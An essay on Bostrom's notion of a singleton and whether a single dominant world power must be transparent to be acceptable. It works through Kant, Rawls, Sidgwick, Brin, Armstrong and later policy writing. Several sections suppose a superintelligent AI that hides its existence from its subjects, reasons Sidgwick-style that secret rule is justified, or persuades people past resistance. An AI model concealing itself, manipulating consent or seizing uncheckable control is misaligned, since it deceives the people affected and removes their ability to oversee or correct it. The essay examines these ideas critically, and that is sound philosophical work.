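# Must a single dominant world power be transparent to be acceptable?

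## What is a singleton, and why would anyone want or fear one?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough that nothing inside or outside it can displace it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and he applies it to arrangements as different as an elected world parliament, a dictatorship and a machine. The nearest older idea is world government, which philosophers have debated for centuries, but Bostrom's concept is broader. People have long asked whether they must be able to see and check what their rulers do, and why, before they can reasonably accept them. That question is harder under a singleton because there is no rival power to turn to. The answer depends partly on what a singleton could be and what it would be for.

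### The definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency with only the first power would be secure but would have little control over its domain, while one with only the second would be an ordinary government with an unusually large territory, which a coup might topple. The first power doesn't rule out elections, since voting out the officeholders no more threatens the agency than a general election threatens a state.

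Bostrom had been trying out versions of the idea for years on a mailing list. His September 1998 message *Re: List of Zone Barriers* defines a singleton as a power without external competition, constrained only by physical nature and standards it sets for itself. It could still choose to host a "tooth-and-claw" competition inside its own borders. Two months later, in Bostrom (1998), *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition, but he was firm that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind". A singleton might have one mind or contain many independent ones. He meant something closer to global efficiency, in which the world as a whole doesn't waste its resources on internal races. He left open what the efficiency would be for, but one goal he offered was letting everyone pursue their own goals without coercion.

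Another member of the list, Peter McCluskey, replied that "noncoercive world government" would be a fair name for this, and that the phrase rightly sounds odd because nobody can satisfy all of those desires at once. A week later, Bostrom distinguished between being free from coercion and getting everything one wants. If people existed as uploads, minds transferred from biological brains to computers, a singleton could arrange their world so that they physically could not injure or rob one another, and otherwise leave them alone. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Nick replies to Peter replying to Nick*, took Bostrom to be describing something like Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. An observer could then describe the whole system as optimizing something, whereas today's world looks like a set of agents in conflict.

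### What counts as one

In the 2005 examples, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, friendly or not, if no other entity could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom even allows for a singleton that its inhabitants never notice.

Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler in the usual sense. In the first, a moral code spreads that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it, and monitoring and enforcement work well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code becomes universal. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society, Bostrom counts the code and its enforcement as a singleton. In the second, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values, and the "agency" consists of those values and everyone who holds them.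 This stretches the word, and it complicates any demand that the singleton be open to the people under it, since the singleton is made up of those same people.

World government is a narrower idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as all humankind united under one common political authority. A universal moral code wouldn't fit that definition, though it might be a singleton. But a government ruling the whole Earth would still fail Bostrom's test for a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization lay within reach, because it might not control these rivals. Two singletons can exist in the same universe if they are too far apart to affect each other.

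A singleton is also more than the strongest state of its day. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says the United States could in theory have used this monopoly to become an unchallengeable global government, and that people seriously discussed the options at the time. It did not do so, and in 1949 the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The American monopoly met neither part of Bostrom's definition, because it did not stop a rival from catching up and gave the United States no power to tax or draw borders across most of the world. One way to become a singleton is to use such a lead to keep everyone else from catching up.

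### What it could fix

All these arrangements share one property, according to Bostrom, which is the ability to solve global coordination problems. These are situations in which each party acts sensibly on its own account and all of them end up worse off than they needed to be. His first example is an arms race, and a small calculation shows the mechanism. (The numbers are only an illustration; what matters is their order.)

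Two states each decide whether to build a new class of weapon. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both build, each gets 1, since they have spent the money and raised the chance of a catastrophic war without gaining any advantage. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government can see that it does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other builds. So both build, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3. A treaty doesn't obviously help, because the same reasoning applies to the decision to keep it.

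Suppose an agency above both states can detect a weapons programme and impose a loss of 2 on whichever state starts one. A state that builds now gets 2 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and −1 instead of 0 if the other builds, so each does better by holding back. Any certain penalty larger than 1 has the same effect. The agency needs surveillance, the ruler's ability to see what the ruled do, and enough strength that neither state can resist the penalty. The calculation doesn't require that the states be able to see into the agency, so the main argument for having a singleton isn't by itself an argument for a transparent one.

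People made this case about real-world politics long before Bostrom. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The Soviet leadership saw Western proposals of this kind as attempts to impose American capitalism on the world and rejected them, as one would expect from a party that thinks the proposed arbiter would side with its rival.

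Bostrom's remaining examples are further in the future. Hanson modelled a race to colonize space in which the competitors burn up most of the resources they are racing for, and Bostrom thinks a singleton could prevent such a race. A singleton created in advance might also share the benefits of a decisive new technology more evenly than whoever got it first. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worries that evolution among technologically altered humans could lead to an outcome nobody would want. Preventing that would mean controlling our own evolution, which he argues would require a singleton.

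How strong all this is depends on whether the problems really need a single top-level agency. Bostrom himself says only that they "may be unsolvable" without one. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, thinks states can contain destructive technology through binding arrangements of mutual restraint, with no hierarchy above them and less danger of despotism. In terms of the arms-race example, he is proposing that the states inspect and penalize one another. If that works reliably, much of the security case for a world state goes away. (Bostrom's concept is so broad, though, that a system of restraint which enforced itself everywhere might count as a singleton too.)

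### What could go wrong

A singleton might turn out to be bad. States can turn out bad too, but Bostrom points out that outside forces then limit the damage. Competitors overtake a country with a ruinous economic system, or invade it. Some of its people emigrate. Technology and science developed elsewhere spread into it, and reformers can point to more successful societies. Under a bad singleton, all of these correctives would be absent. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasizes that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating.

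The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the loss goes deeper, because the existence of free countries is part of what has kept totalitarian regimes short-lived. Writing on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China relaxed after Mao's death. Caplan sees succession as the weak point, because a totalitarian state survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. If the state has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn abroad demoralizes them. A world government would have no rivals and so would not face this dilemma. Three regimes are weak evidence for a general law, and Caplan treats it as an open question whether their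 short lives were inherent or lucky. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that outside comparison helped to end some of them.

Immanuel Kant also expected a universal monarchy to become a tyranny, but he didn't expect it to last. He thought laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a "soulless despotism" would eventually collapse into anarchy. That mechanism relies on distance, and a ruler in 1795 had no way to watch a whole continent. The technologies Bostrom worries about, especially advanced surveillance, would remove that limit. Herb Kahler, a reader who commented under Caplan's Econlib post, had a different reason for optimism. He argued that a would-be world despot would lack a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for emergency powers. He has a point, although Stalin's purges suggest that enemies at home can serve the same purpose.

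As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could still make some comparisons and move between them. But the singleton would have to keep choosing to do this, and the people who most needed the remedy would be living under one that didn't. Getting to a singleton could also be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to create it by force while others could still fight back. Rousseau raised a similar doubt about a federation of Europe in the eighteenth century. He thought that only a revolution could establish one, and that creating it might do more harm in the moment than it would prevent for ages.

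### Why a lasting tyranny counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition covers outcomes that need not kill anyone. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists two that involve a world government. In one, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, makes its rule immune to rebellion, and permanently stops technological progress. In the other, progress continues, but an intolerant regime allows only a small part of the good that an advanced civilization could achieve. Bostrom notes that a small group could form such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* classes a lasting global totalitarian regime as what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an "enforced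 unrecoverable dystopia".

Whether a regime counts as an existential catastrophe by this definition depends mostly on whether its harm is permanent. Nazi Germany was about as bad as a government can be, but it doesn't count, because it ended and the world recovered. A much milder world regime could count if it permanently closed off most of what people might have gone on to do.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last a thousand or more at 5%. Any such estimate is a guess, as Caplan says of his own. He also argued that people promoting world government to protect against other global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for this one.

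### Will there be one?

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. In 1998 he had proposed a stronger "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton would form in the not-too-distant future. The later version gives no date and leaves open whether the singleton would be permanent.

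Bostrom's evidence is mostly a historical trend, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and, more recently, international bodies. He adds that new technology could help, as could a disaster that made the need for coordination obvious, and he observes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. He also lists opposing forces, such as cryptography, which makes central control harder. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because empires have broken up as well as formed, and the last step, from many sovereign powers to one, has never happened. The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, because states struggle for recognition as individuals do and war keeps getting more destructive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts his view with that of many theorists who consider a world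 state infeasible or undesirable. Bostrom's claim is easier to defend than Wendt's, since a moral code or converged values would also make it true, so someone could accept it and still think a world state unlikely.

The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), on Technically Exists, objects to the definition itself. It doubts that any agency could have the first of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to prevent all threats to its existence. An inevitable threat is one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat does this to every possible agency. The heat death of the universe is a good candidate, because no information processing can take place at maximum entropy, and an agency presumably needs to process information. Another is the decay of a false vacuum, in which a bubble of lower-energy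 space spreads at the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. If even one such threat exists, no agency can have the first power, and strictly speaking there can be no singletons.

The objection looks right if the definition is taken literally. But "threats" can be read as anyone who might overthrow the agency or compete with it, and the 1998 wording already suggests this reading because it allows physical nature as a constraint. Bostrom similarly doesn't count the eventual exhaustion of the universe's resources as an existential risk, since humanity could have realized a good part of its potential by then. On this reading a singleton doesn't have to last forever, though a tyrannical one that only the heat death of the universe could end would still outlast all of its subjects.

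## What would it mean for a singleton to be transparent?

Nobody outside a singleton can correct it, so correction has to come from the people inside, and they can only object to what they know about. That is the usual reason for wanting a ruler to be transparent, meaning that the people under it can see and check what it does and why. But a ruler can be open in one respect and closed in another. How transparent a singleton is depends on four questions:

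1. Who sees whom?
2. What do they see: the ruler's existence, its decisions, its reasons, its goals or its capabilities?
3. When do they see it?
4. Can they verify it, or can they only read what the ruler publishes?

A transparent singleton could be one where the people can see the ruler, the ruler can see the people, or both. Transparency also depends on whether people know what their neighbours know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) distinguishes general knowledge, where each person knows something, from mutual knowledge, where each also knows that the others know it. Under a ruler who punishes dissent, a million people might each know about a massacre and stay quiet because none of them can tell whether anyone else would speak up.

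A government can reveal its decisions without its reasons, for example by publishing its laws but not the advice behind them. It might also state its goals honestly while concealing weapons that would let it change those goals at will. Capabilities are easy to overlook, but people who don't know what a ruler could do can't tell whether it is holding back.

The timing of disclosure affects what people can do in response. They can try to stop a plan if they hear of it in advance, but if the archives open fifty years later, it is too late, and the officials responsible are probably dead. Ordinary states often delay disclosure, for instance by sealing the bids for a public contract until they have awarded it. Delay is more serious when nobody can reverse the decision, and a singleton could make many such decisions.

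People might be unable to verify the records a singleton released. Richard Nixon's White House tapes had a gap of about eighteen minutes, and the public condemned him for it. They could do so because the gap was audible and because courts he didn't control had demanded the tapes. A singleton that ran every court and archive might be able to release an altered tape that sounded complete, and people would have no way to tell whether it was genuine.

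### Two cities with the same cameras

The physicist and novelist David Brin described two cities of the near future in *The Challenge of an Open Society* (1998). Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post and rooftop, and street crime has nearly vanished. In one city, the cameras send their pictures to police headquarters, where officers scan them for offences and perhaps for signs of dissent. In the other, anyone can call up the view from any camera on a wristwatch. A woman out walking checks that nobody is waiting around the next corner. An officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because she knows that many strangers may be watching. Citizens can't look into homes, but they can watch police headquarters, including the room from which the police control the cameras.

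Both cities have surveillance, but only the city with the wristwatches has transparency. That transparency is also mutual, meaning that rulers and ruled can observe each other equally. A government could be transparent without surveilling its people, by putting cameras in its own offices and leaving everybody else alone. Brin thinks this is unrealistic, because cameras will keep getting smaller and the powerful will have them even if the law forbids it. People in the police-run city might even believe official statements that the cameras are gone when the authorities have only hidden them better.

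Brin uses a restaurant to explain why mutual visibility might protect people. Diners mostly don't stare at one another, partly because they would probably be caught. If the restaurant put up paper screens to stop the staring, someone could poke a hole in one and watch without any risk. But the comparison works best among equals. A diner who gets caught is embarrassed, while a singleton might not care, and whether visibility restrains a ruler who holds all the force is a separate problem.

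A later blog post that takes its title from Brin's book, *The Transparent Society*, defends his proposal, but some of its readers were unconvinced. One expected any real attempt to expose ordinary lives while the people at the top kept their privacy for some nice-sounding reason, which would recreate the police-run city. Another pointed out that people with equal access to raw information may be very unequal in their ability to process it. If the government can search a billion hours of video and a citizen can watch only one hour at a time, they can't observe each other equally, even with access to the same files.

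The researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2013 essay *Singleton* lists "complete transparency" among several features people have proposed to keep a world government from becoming tyrannical. He explains it as "not simply the government spying on its people, but the other way round". This sounds close to Brin's city of wristwatches, but it counts as transparency because the people can see the government.

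### Three hard cases

Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that might make itself "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants". It could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people alone. On one reading, people know that the machine exists and can look up what it does, but rarely have reason to think about it, much as most people rarely think about their water supply. A singleton like this could be very transparent. On the other reading, people don't know that the machine exists. It then fails on the most basic item in the list, and publishing its decisions or goals would reveal that it exists. Cannon (2009), in *Is God a Subtle Singleton?*, compares Bostrom's machine to the god of some theistic views. The comparison fits the second reading, because people might or might not believe in such a ruler but would have no way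 to check.

A ruler could publish every record it has, truthfully and at once, and people might still be unable to follow the reasons for its decisions. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard expects something like this from advanced AI, because many of its actions will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. His paper *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) criticizes a set of 23 principles for AI development, two of which called for transparency about why an AI had caused harm and about how it reached judicial decisions. Hibbard thought these two were much too narrow and wanted openness about a system's purpose and the means it uses. That seems a sensible fallback, since people may be able to understand what a ruler is trying to achieve even if they can't follow each step. But a ruler can easily lie about its purpose, and people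 who can't follow its steps will find it hard to tell whether those steps serve the stated purpose.

A universal moral code that enforces itself, another of Bostrom's examples, has no officials to inspect. Its followers are both the rulers and the ruled, so when they monitor one another, the difference between transparency and surveillance mostly disappears. The code must be fairly well known for people to follow it, but it could still be opaque in other ways. Perhaps nobody remembers what the rules were for, or can see their combined effect on a whole society. Transparency in this case has to mean that people can find out what the rules are, why they have them and how well others follow them.

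### Kant's publicity test

Philosophers have asked whether a power that must hide what it is doing can be acting justly at all. Immanuel Kant proposed a test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). It applies to maxims, the rules on which people act, and it condemns any action affecting the rights of others if its maxim is "incompatible with publicity". His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some maxims succeed only if they stay secret, because announcing them would make everyone resist.
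2. If one can foresee by reason alone that everyone would resist, the only explanation is that the maxim threatens everyone with injustice.
3. So a maxim that must stay secret for this reason is unjust.

One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour because the neighbour's land cuts its own territory in two. If it announced this policy, the small states would unite against it, or other powers would compete for the neighbour's land. Kant concludes that the policy is illegitimate. His publicity test can only rule maxims out, so one that passes may still be unjust. The test is also hypothetical, since it depends on whether the agent could announce the maxim and doesn't by itself require anyone to publish anything.

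Suppose a benevolent machine guardian prevents wars, harms nobody, and hides its existence because it predicts that people would fight it if they knew. Announcing this plan would defeat it, so the guardian seems to fail the test. But the fact that people would resist is a weak reason to call the plan unjust. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia without ruining it, and that doesn't make the raid unjust. The philosopher David Luban, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that the failure of an announced plan is a sign of injustice only if people would have morally good grounds for making it fail. Mere panic about machines wouldn't count against the guardian, but an objection to being governed without any say might. Luban's revision is plausible, but it requires knowing what people are owed before applying the test.

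The result also depends on how generally one states the maxim. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. An agency can't explain a particular refusal without giving away the secret, but legislators can debate the general rule in public. A society could in principle do the same with a guardian, by publicly agreeing to permit one while leaving open whether it exists. That would be much better than a guardian nobody had agreed to, though people still couldn't check whether it was keeping to the terms.

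Power causes a worse problem for Kant. He argues that a people can't announce that it will rebel when it sees fit, because there would then be no real head of state. But a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten to execute the leaders of any rebellion, because he loses nothing by saying so. So the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims pass Kant's test. A singleton is the extreme case. An openly cruel one would pass because it could announce all its plans and still carry them out, while the hidden guardian would fail because it fears resistance. We can avoid this result by asking what ideally rational people would accept, which seems to be what Kant wanted. But then people's actual ability to resist no longer matters, and Kant's examples don't help much because they all depend on it.

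The blog post *Publicity (I)* (2009) criticizes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on publicity for omitting a later formula of Kant's, under which maxims that need publicity to succeed agree with both right and politics. Kant reasons that a policy that works only once people stop distrusting it must serve ends they share. This reasoning fits a government that depends on willing taxpayers and soldiers. But a singleton that could do everything without anyone's cooperation would have few maxims that need publicity, so the formula would seldom give people a reason to trust it.

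### Rawls and rules that people can know

The twentieth-century political philosopher John Rawls thought that principles of justice are meant to give citizens a shared standard for examining, in front of one another, whether their institutions are just. A principle can do this only if people know it, know that others know it, and can work out what it requires of them. They must also be able to tell, at least roughly, whether others are complying. So a principle that works only while people are ignorant of it can't be a principle of justice in Rawls's sense, however good its results are.

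The hidden guardian fails Rawls's test more clearly than it fails Kant's. People living under it would notice that wars had stopped, but would credit their treaties or diplomats. They couldn't discuss whether the terms of the peace were fair, because they wouldn't know that anyone had set terms. The ruler with incomprehensible records fails too, because Rawls requires that people actually be able to find out what they need to know.

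The moral code does better, but it may be hard to verify. Rawls doesn't need people to check every individual. People can see that others generally don't drop litter without knowing whether a particular neighbour does. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that even this demands too much. During the Second World War, people in Britain expected everyone to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice that meant. Observers couldn't tell whether many people were doing enough, and some people couldn't even tell about themselves. Cohen thought the expectation was still a real demand of justice, and that it rested on good faith. Rawls's defenders can reply that loose standards are tolerable when each person's sacrifice is small compared with the benefit. When the sacrifice grows, people reasonably want to know that others aren't exploiting them. A code that coordinated the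 whole world could require large sacrifices, so this reply suggests that it would need more checking than most moral codes get.

Philosophers also dispute whether morality has to be public at all. Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for teaching, public acceptance and justifying one's behaviour to others. Ben Eggleston, in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013), distinguishes three versions of such a condition and rejects even the most plausible one as question-begging and unreasonably demanding. The charge of question-begging has some force against Rawls too, because someone who thinks that only outcomes matter has no reason yet to agree that principles of justice must serve as a public standard. But one can agree with Eggleston about moral theories and still want publicity from rulers, because rulers, unlike theories,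 force people to comply.

### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, gave the classic argument on the other side:

1. An act is right if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain than anything else the agent could do.
2. The effects of an act can depend on how many people imitate it, and so on how many people know about it. An army can break a bridge that would hold any single traveller.
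3. So an act can be right if the agent does it secretly and wrong if the agent does it openly.
4. The same reasoning applies to teaching this doctrine, because people might misuse it to excuse harmful lies. Those who accept it should therefore keep the doctrine itself fairly secret.

Sidgwick admitted that this was paradoxical and that ordinary moral opinion rejects it. He also limited it, because he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be confident that a secret exception would do no harm, and he noted that concealment damages the person's own habits of truthfulness. He expected the difficulty to vanish in a society made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians, since nobody there could assume that others would act on different principles.

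If concealment leads to the best outcome, Sidgwick's premises permit the hidden guardian to hide, and may require it. His limits on secrecy might be looser for a superintelligence than for a human, because it could be much better at predicting whether a secret would get out and what would happen if it did. But the ruler makes this argument to itself, and as Luban says, even if the wise and the leaders are both few, it doesn't follow that the leaders are wise. A deluded ruler, or one that merely liked being in charge, could reason the same way, and the people under it couldn't tell it apart from a benevolent one.

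Sidgwick himself gives another reason for caution, which is that social disapproval can restrain bad conduct only if people know about it. A singleton may lack the other checks that can remain in an ordinary state when disapproval fails. So even someone who accepts all of Sidgwick's premises has good reason not to support a hidden singleton in advance, although they might have to concede afterwards that a particular one had acted rightly.

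### A safeguard or something owed

Some of these arguments treat openness as a means to something else. Brin mostly argues this way. He thinks criticism is the only cure we have found for error, that leaders hate hearing it, and that tyrants have always been most vulnerable when their subjects could see how they used their power. Rawls's followers argue similarly that openness makes institutions more stable, because people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just. If some other arrangement prevented abuse and kept the peace equally well, these would no longer be reasons to prefer openness.

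Other arguments would still hold. One appeals to political autonomy, a person's interest in understanding the constraints on her life well enough to endorse them freely. Another appeals to civic friendship, the good that people share when they knowingly maintain fair institutions together. Rawls compares this to the pride orchestra members take in a good performance, which they couldn't share if they couldn't hear one another play.

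The hidden guardian helps to separate the two kinds of reason. If it never makes a mistake and never abuses anyone, openness has nothing to prevent. But someone living under it who believes that her generation learned to live in peace is mistaken about one of the central facts of her life, and she never had a chance to accept or refuse the arrangement. This plausibly wrongs her, though some critics of Rawls deny that people have a weighty interest in political autonomy. It is harder to believe that the wrong outweighs everything else. Armstrong answers anyone who thinks a singleton is worthless without some favoured feature by saying that some democracies today probably lack it too, and by asking whether human extinction would be better than living in one of them. His reply shows that the value of openness has a limit, but people could be owed an explanation even if openness is not worth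 human extinction.

The two kinds of reason also call for different kinds of transparency. If transparency is a safeguard, it might be enough for a small group of competent, independent inspectors to see everything. But if people are owed openness, the ruler has to explain itself to ordinary people in a form they can follow, even if the inspectors are already satisfied.

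## Where could the line between an acceptable and an unacceptable singleton be drawn?

Whether a singleton has to be transparent to be acceptable depends on what "acceptable" means. In *Singleton*, Armstrong defines an acceptable singleton as one that is "at least as good as any developed democratic government of today". He had to say which outcomes count as good before he could compare the existential risk that a world government would remove with the tyranny risk it would add, meaning the probability that it becomes a lasting despotism.

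### As good as today's democracies

Armstrong expected critics to call this standard conservative, or even cowardly. Present governments waste a great deal, and a world that never did better than them would miss huge opportunities. He mainly replies that people with very different moral views can agree on the standard. Libertarians and socialists want different ideal governments and have different complaints about existing ones, but nearly all of them would prefer a democratic singleton to a despotic one. A low standard therefore lets researchers start estimating probabilities before they settle which government is ideal.

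A higher bar would also require more predictions. Suppose a libertarian counts only a libertarian paradise as acceptable. She has to estimate the chance that the world adopts her preferred arrangement, and then the chance that it is as good as she imagines. If these are 20% and 30% (invented numbers), she has only a 6% chance of getting what she wanted. She would also struggle to estimate the second chance, because enthusiasts are especially unreliable judges of their own schemes. Armstrong would prefer investigators with no stake in the answer, though he admits it would be hard to motivate them. He adds that specific details about the future trigger biases that make reasoning less accurate, even though it often feels more accurate.

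His other argument is that a democratic singleton's inefficiency wouldn't matter much in the long run, because the singleton would probably be transitional: AI or some other radical technology would soon change everything again. This seems to be his weakest reason. A singleton might use its supremacy to keep its institutions as they are. And if it is transitional, how well it governs at the start matters less than what it turns into, which the standard doesn't cover.

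Another possible objection is that the bar is too high. Most people alive today don't live under a developed democratic government, so a singleton slightly worse than all of those governments could still be an improvement for most of the world, even though it would be unacceptable by Armstrong's standard.

The word "any" makes the standard ambiguous. On a lenient reading, a singleton has to match at least one developed democracy, so the worst of them sets the standard. On a strict reading, it has to match every one of them, so the best does. The strict reading is closer to ordinary usage, since a runner who is "as fast as any in the club" is at least level with the fastest. But Armstrong probably meant the lenient one. He calls his definition minimalist, and nearly every developed democracy would itself fail the strict standard. He also replies to people who insist on some favoured feature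 that some present democracies lack it too, which makes sense only if matching those democracies is good enough.

The ambiguity of "good" matters more for transparency. If "good" refers only to how people's lives go, a singleton could meet the standard while telling its people almost nothing. If it includes people's ability to question and dismiss their rulers, a singleton must be roughly as open as elections require, because voters can't judge their rulers without knowing what they have done. Neither version requires complete transparency, since today's developed democracies all keep military and intelligence secrets. But a singleton with the same secrecy rules might still be worse than they are, because foreign journalists and governments expose some of what a democracy hides.

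### An "OK outcome"

Bostrom's Maxipok rule sets a much lower bar. It advises people pursuing the impartial good to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is a rule of thumb for choosing actions and doesn't classify regimes directly, but it implies that a singleton is OK unless it leads to such a catastrophe. A world government could be more corrupt and secretive than any present democracy and still be OK. An oppressive one could also be OK if it didn't last.

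Under this rule, secrecy matters only if it changes the likelihood of a catastrophe. It counts against a singleton if it makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by hiding a slide into permanent tyranny, and in the singleton's favour if it makes a catastrophe less likely, for instance by keeping weapon designs from terrorists.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the research organization Forethought criticizes the rule using a hypothetical world government. In this scenario, small terrorist groups can kill everyone with bioweapons, and there is a 1% chance that this happens during the century. A strong world government would reduce the chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

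To compare the options, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe under the status quo, and K the expected value of the future if the world does avoid it. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities with the world government. The government changes the total expected value by

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first term is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good the future is without one. If K is 100 and bioterrorism is the only existential risk, the first term is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government makes the future worse by 4, but it is still the better choice under Maxipok because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse". With these assumptions, the government is worth having only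 if the share of value it destroys is smaller than the extinction risk it removes. If the risk were 10%, a 5% loss would be worth accepting.

Bostrom has a possible defence, because he thinks the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, and he suggests that many sufficiently good civilizations would move towards the best path over time. If he is right, a permanent 5% loss would be rare. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of a dictator with permanent control of the world, whose society could be anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what he wanted. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid learning it so that his preferences wouldn't change. The objection is strong for singletons because a ruler whom nobody can displace has no competitors pushing him in any particular direction.

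### Decency and the right to rule

Rawls's standard depends more on how a regime treats the people under it than on how good the future will be. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked which undemocratic societies liberal ones should accept as members in good standing of international society. He called the ones that qualify "decent". A decent society isn't aggressive towards others and respects basic human rights. Its officials sincerely believe that its laws follow an idea of the common good and are willing to defend those laws in public. Its members may not have equal votes, but the government consults them through the groups they belong to. They can dissent, and officials must take their objections seriously and reply. His imaginary example, Kazanistan, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions.

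This standard requires a limited kind of transparency. A decent government can keep its archives closed, but it has to give reasons for its laws and answer objections to them, so a government that ruled by unexplained orders would not meet the standard.

Rawls didn't design his standard of decency for a singleton, and it doesn't transfer easily. He was working out the foreign policy of liberal societies, and a society's own members may have good reason to change it even if foreigners ought to tolerate it. He also thought that a decent society without full religious liberty must let people emigrate, and nobody can emigrate from a world state. And he shared Kant's pessimism about world government. It seems best to treat decency as a minimum requirement for a singleton and leave open whether it is enough.

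*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) comes closer to the problem because it discusses bodies that make rules for much of the world, such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. It defines legitimacy as the right to rule. If an institution is legitimate, its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and other people have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they dislike a particular rule. A club member who agreed to follow the club's rules can have this kind of reason to follow one she finds pointless. An institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree too much about justice to make it the test, and because progress towards justice needs institutions that work.

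They consider three simple tests and find each one inadequate:

- The consent of states isn't enough, because many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on.
- The consent of democratic states is better, but weak states can't really afford to refuse, and it does little for people who live elsewhere.
- Worldwide democracy asks for something that doesn't exist yet, since there is no global public that regularly discusses common problems as one political community.

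Buchanan and Keohane's own standard includes minimal moral acceptability, which an institution lacks if it persists in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to subsistence, physical security and freedom from slavery. The institution should also bring benefits that the alternatives don't, and live up to its declared goals and procedures. Because people will still disagree about what else it ought to do, Buchanan and Keohane add that it must have "epistemic virtues", features that help outside people and organizations criticize and revise its goals. Outsiders can't do this without reliable information about the institution, so openness is part of the right to rule.

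An institution could therefore meet either their standard or Armstrong's and fail the other. Buchanan and Keohane could accept an unelected institution if outsiders can see and contest what it does, while Armstrong could accept a closed one if people live well enough under it. However, the institutions Buchanan and Keohane had in mind don't claim a monopoly on force and need the consent of states for their major actions. A singleton would have much more power, so it would be odd to hold it to a lower standard. Parts of their standard also don't make sense under a world state, because there would be no independent democratic states to give continuing consent, and it is hard to show that a ruler is better than the alternatives when none exist. The openness requirement would still make sense, because critics need only be outside the institution. They could work at newspapers and universities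 within the singleton's territory, provided it left these independent.

Another option is to draw no line. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, list twelve properties that would make the transition to superintelligent machines go better from many political points of view. One is that somebody takes drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination. This might require the option of establishing a singleton. Another is that everyone exposed to the risks gets a share of the benefits. Transparency isn't on the list, though they don't claim the list is complete.

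Bostrom and colleagues say that people would need to re-examine the principles of legitimacy, consent, participation and accountability. Political participation, for example, brings in information, makes sure that decisions reflect many interests, and may be good in itself. A superintelligence might gather the information and learn people's preferences without asking them, so only the last reason would remain. Consent could be undermined by what Bostrom and colleagues call a "super-persuader", a machine that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. A singleton with such a machine could hold honest elections and win every one, and publishing all its records wouldn't help voters who could no longer resist its arguments. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, a safeguard that neither elections nor open archives provide.

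### Can narrow scope replace openness?

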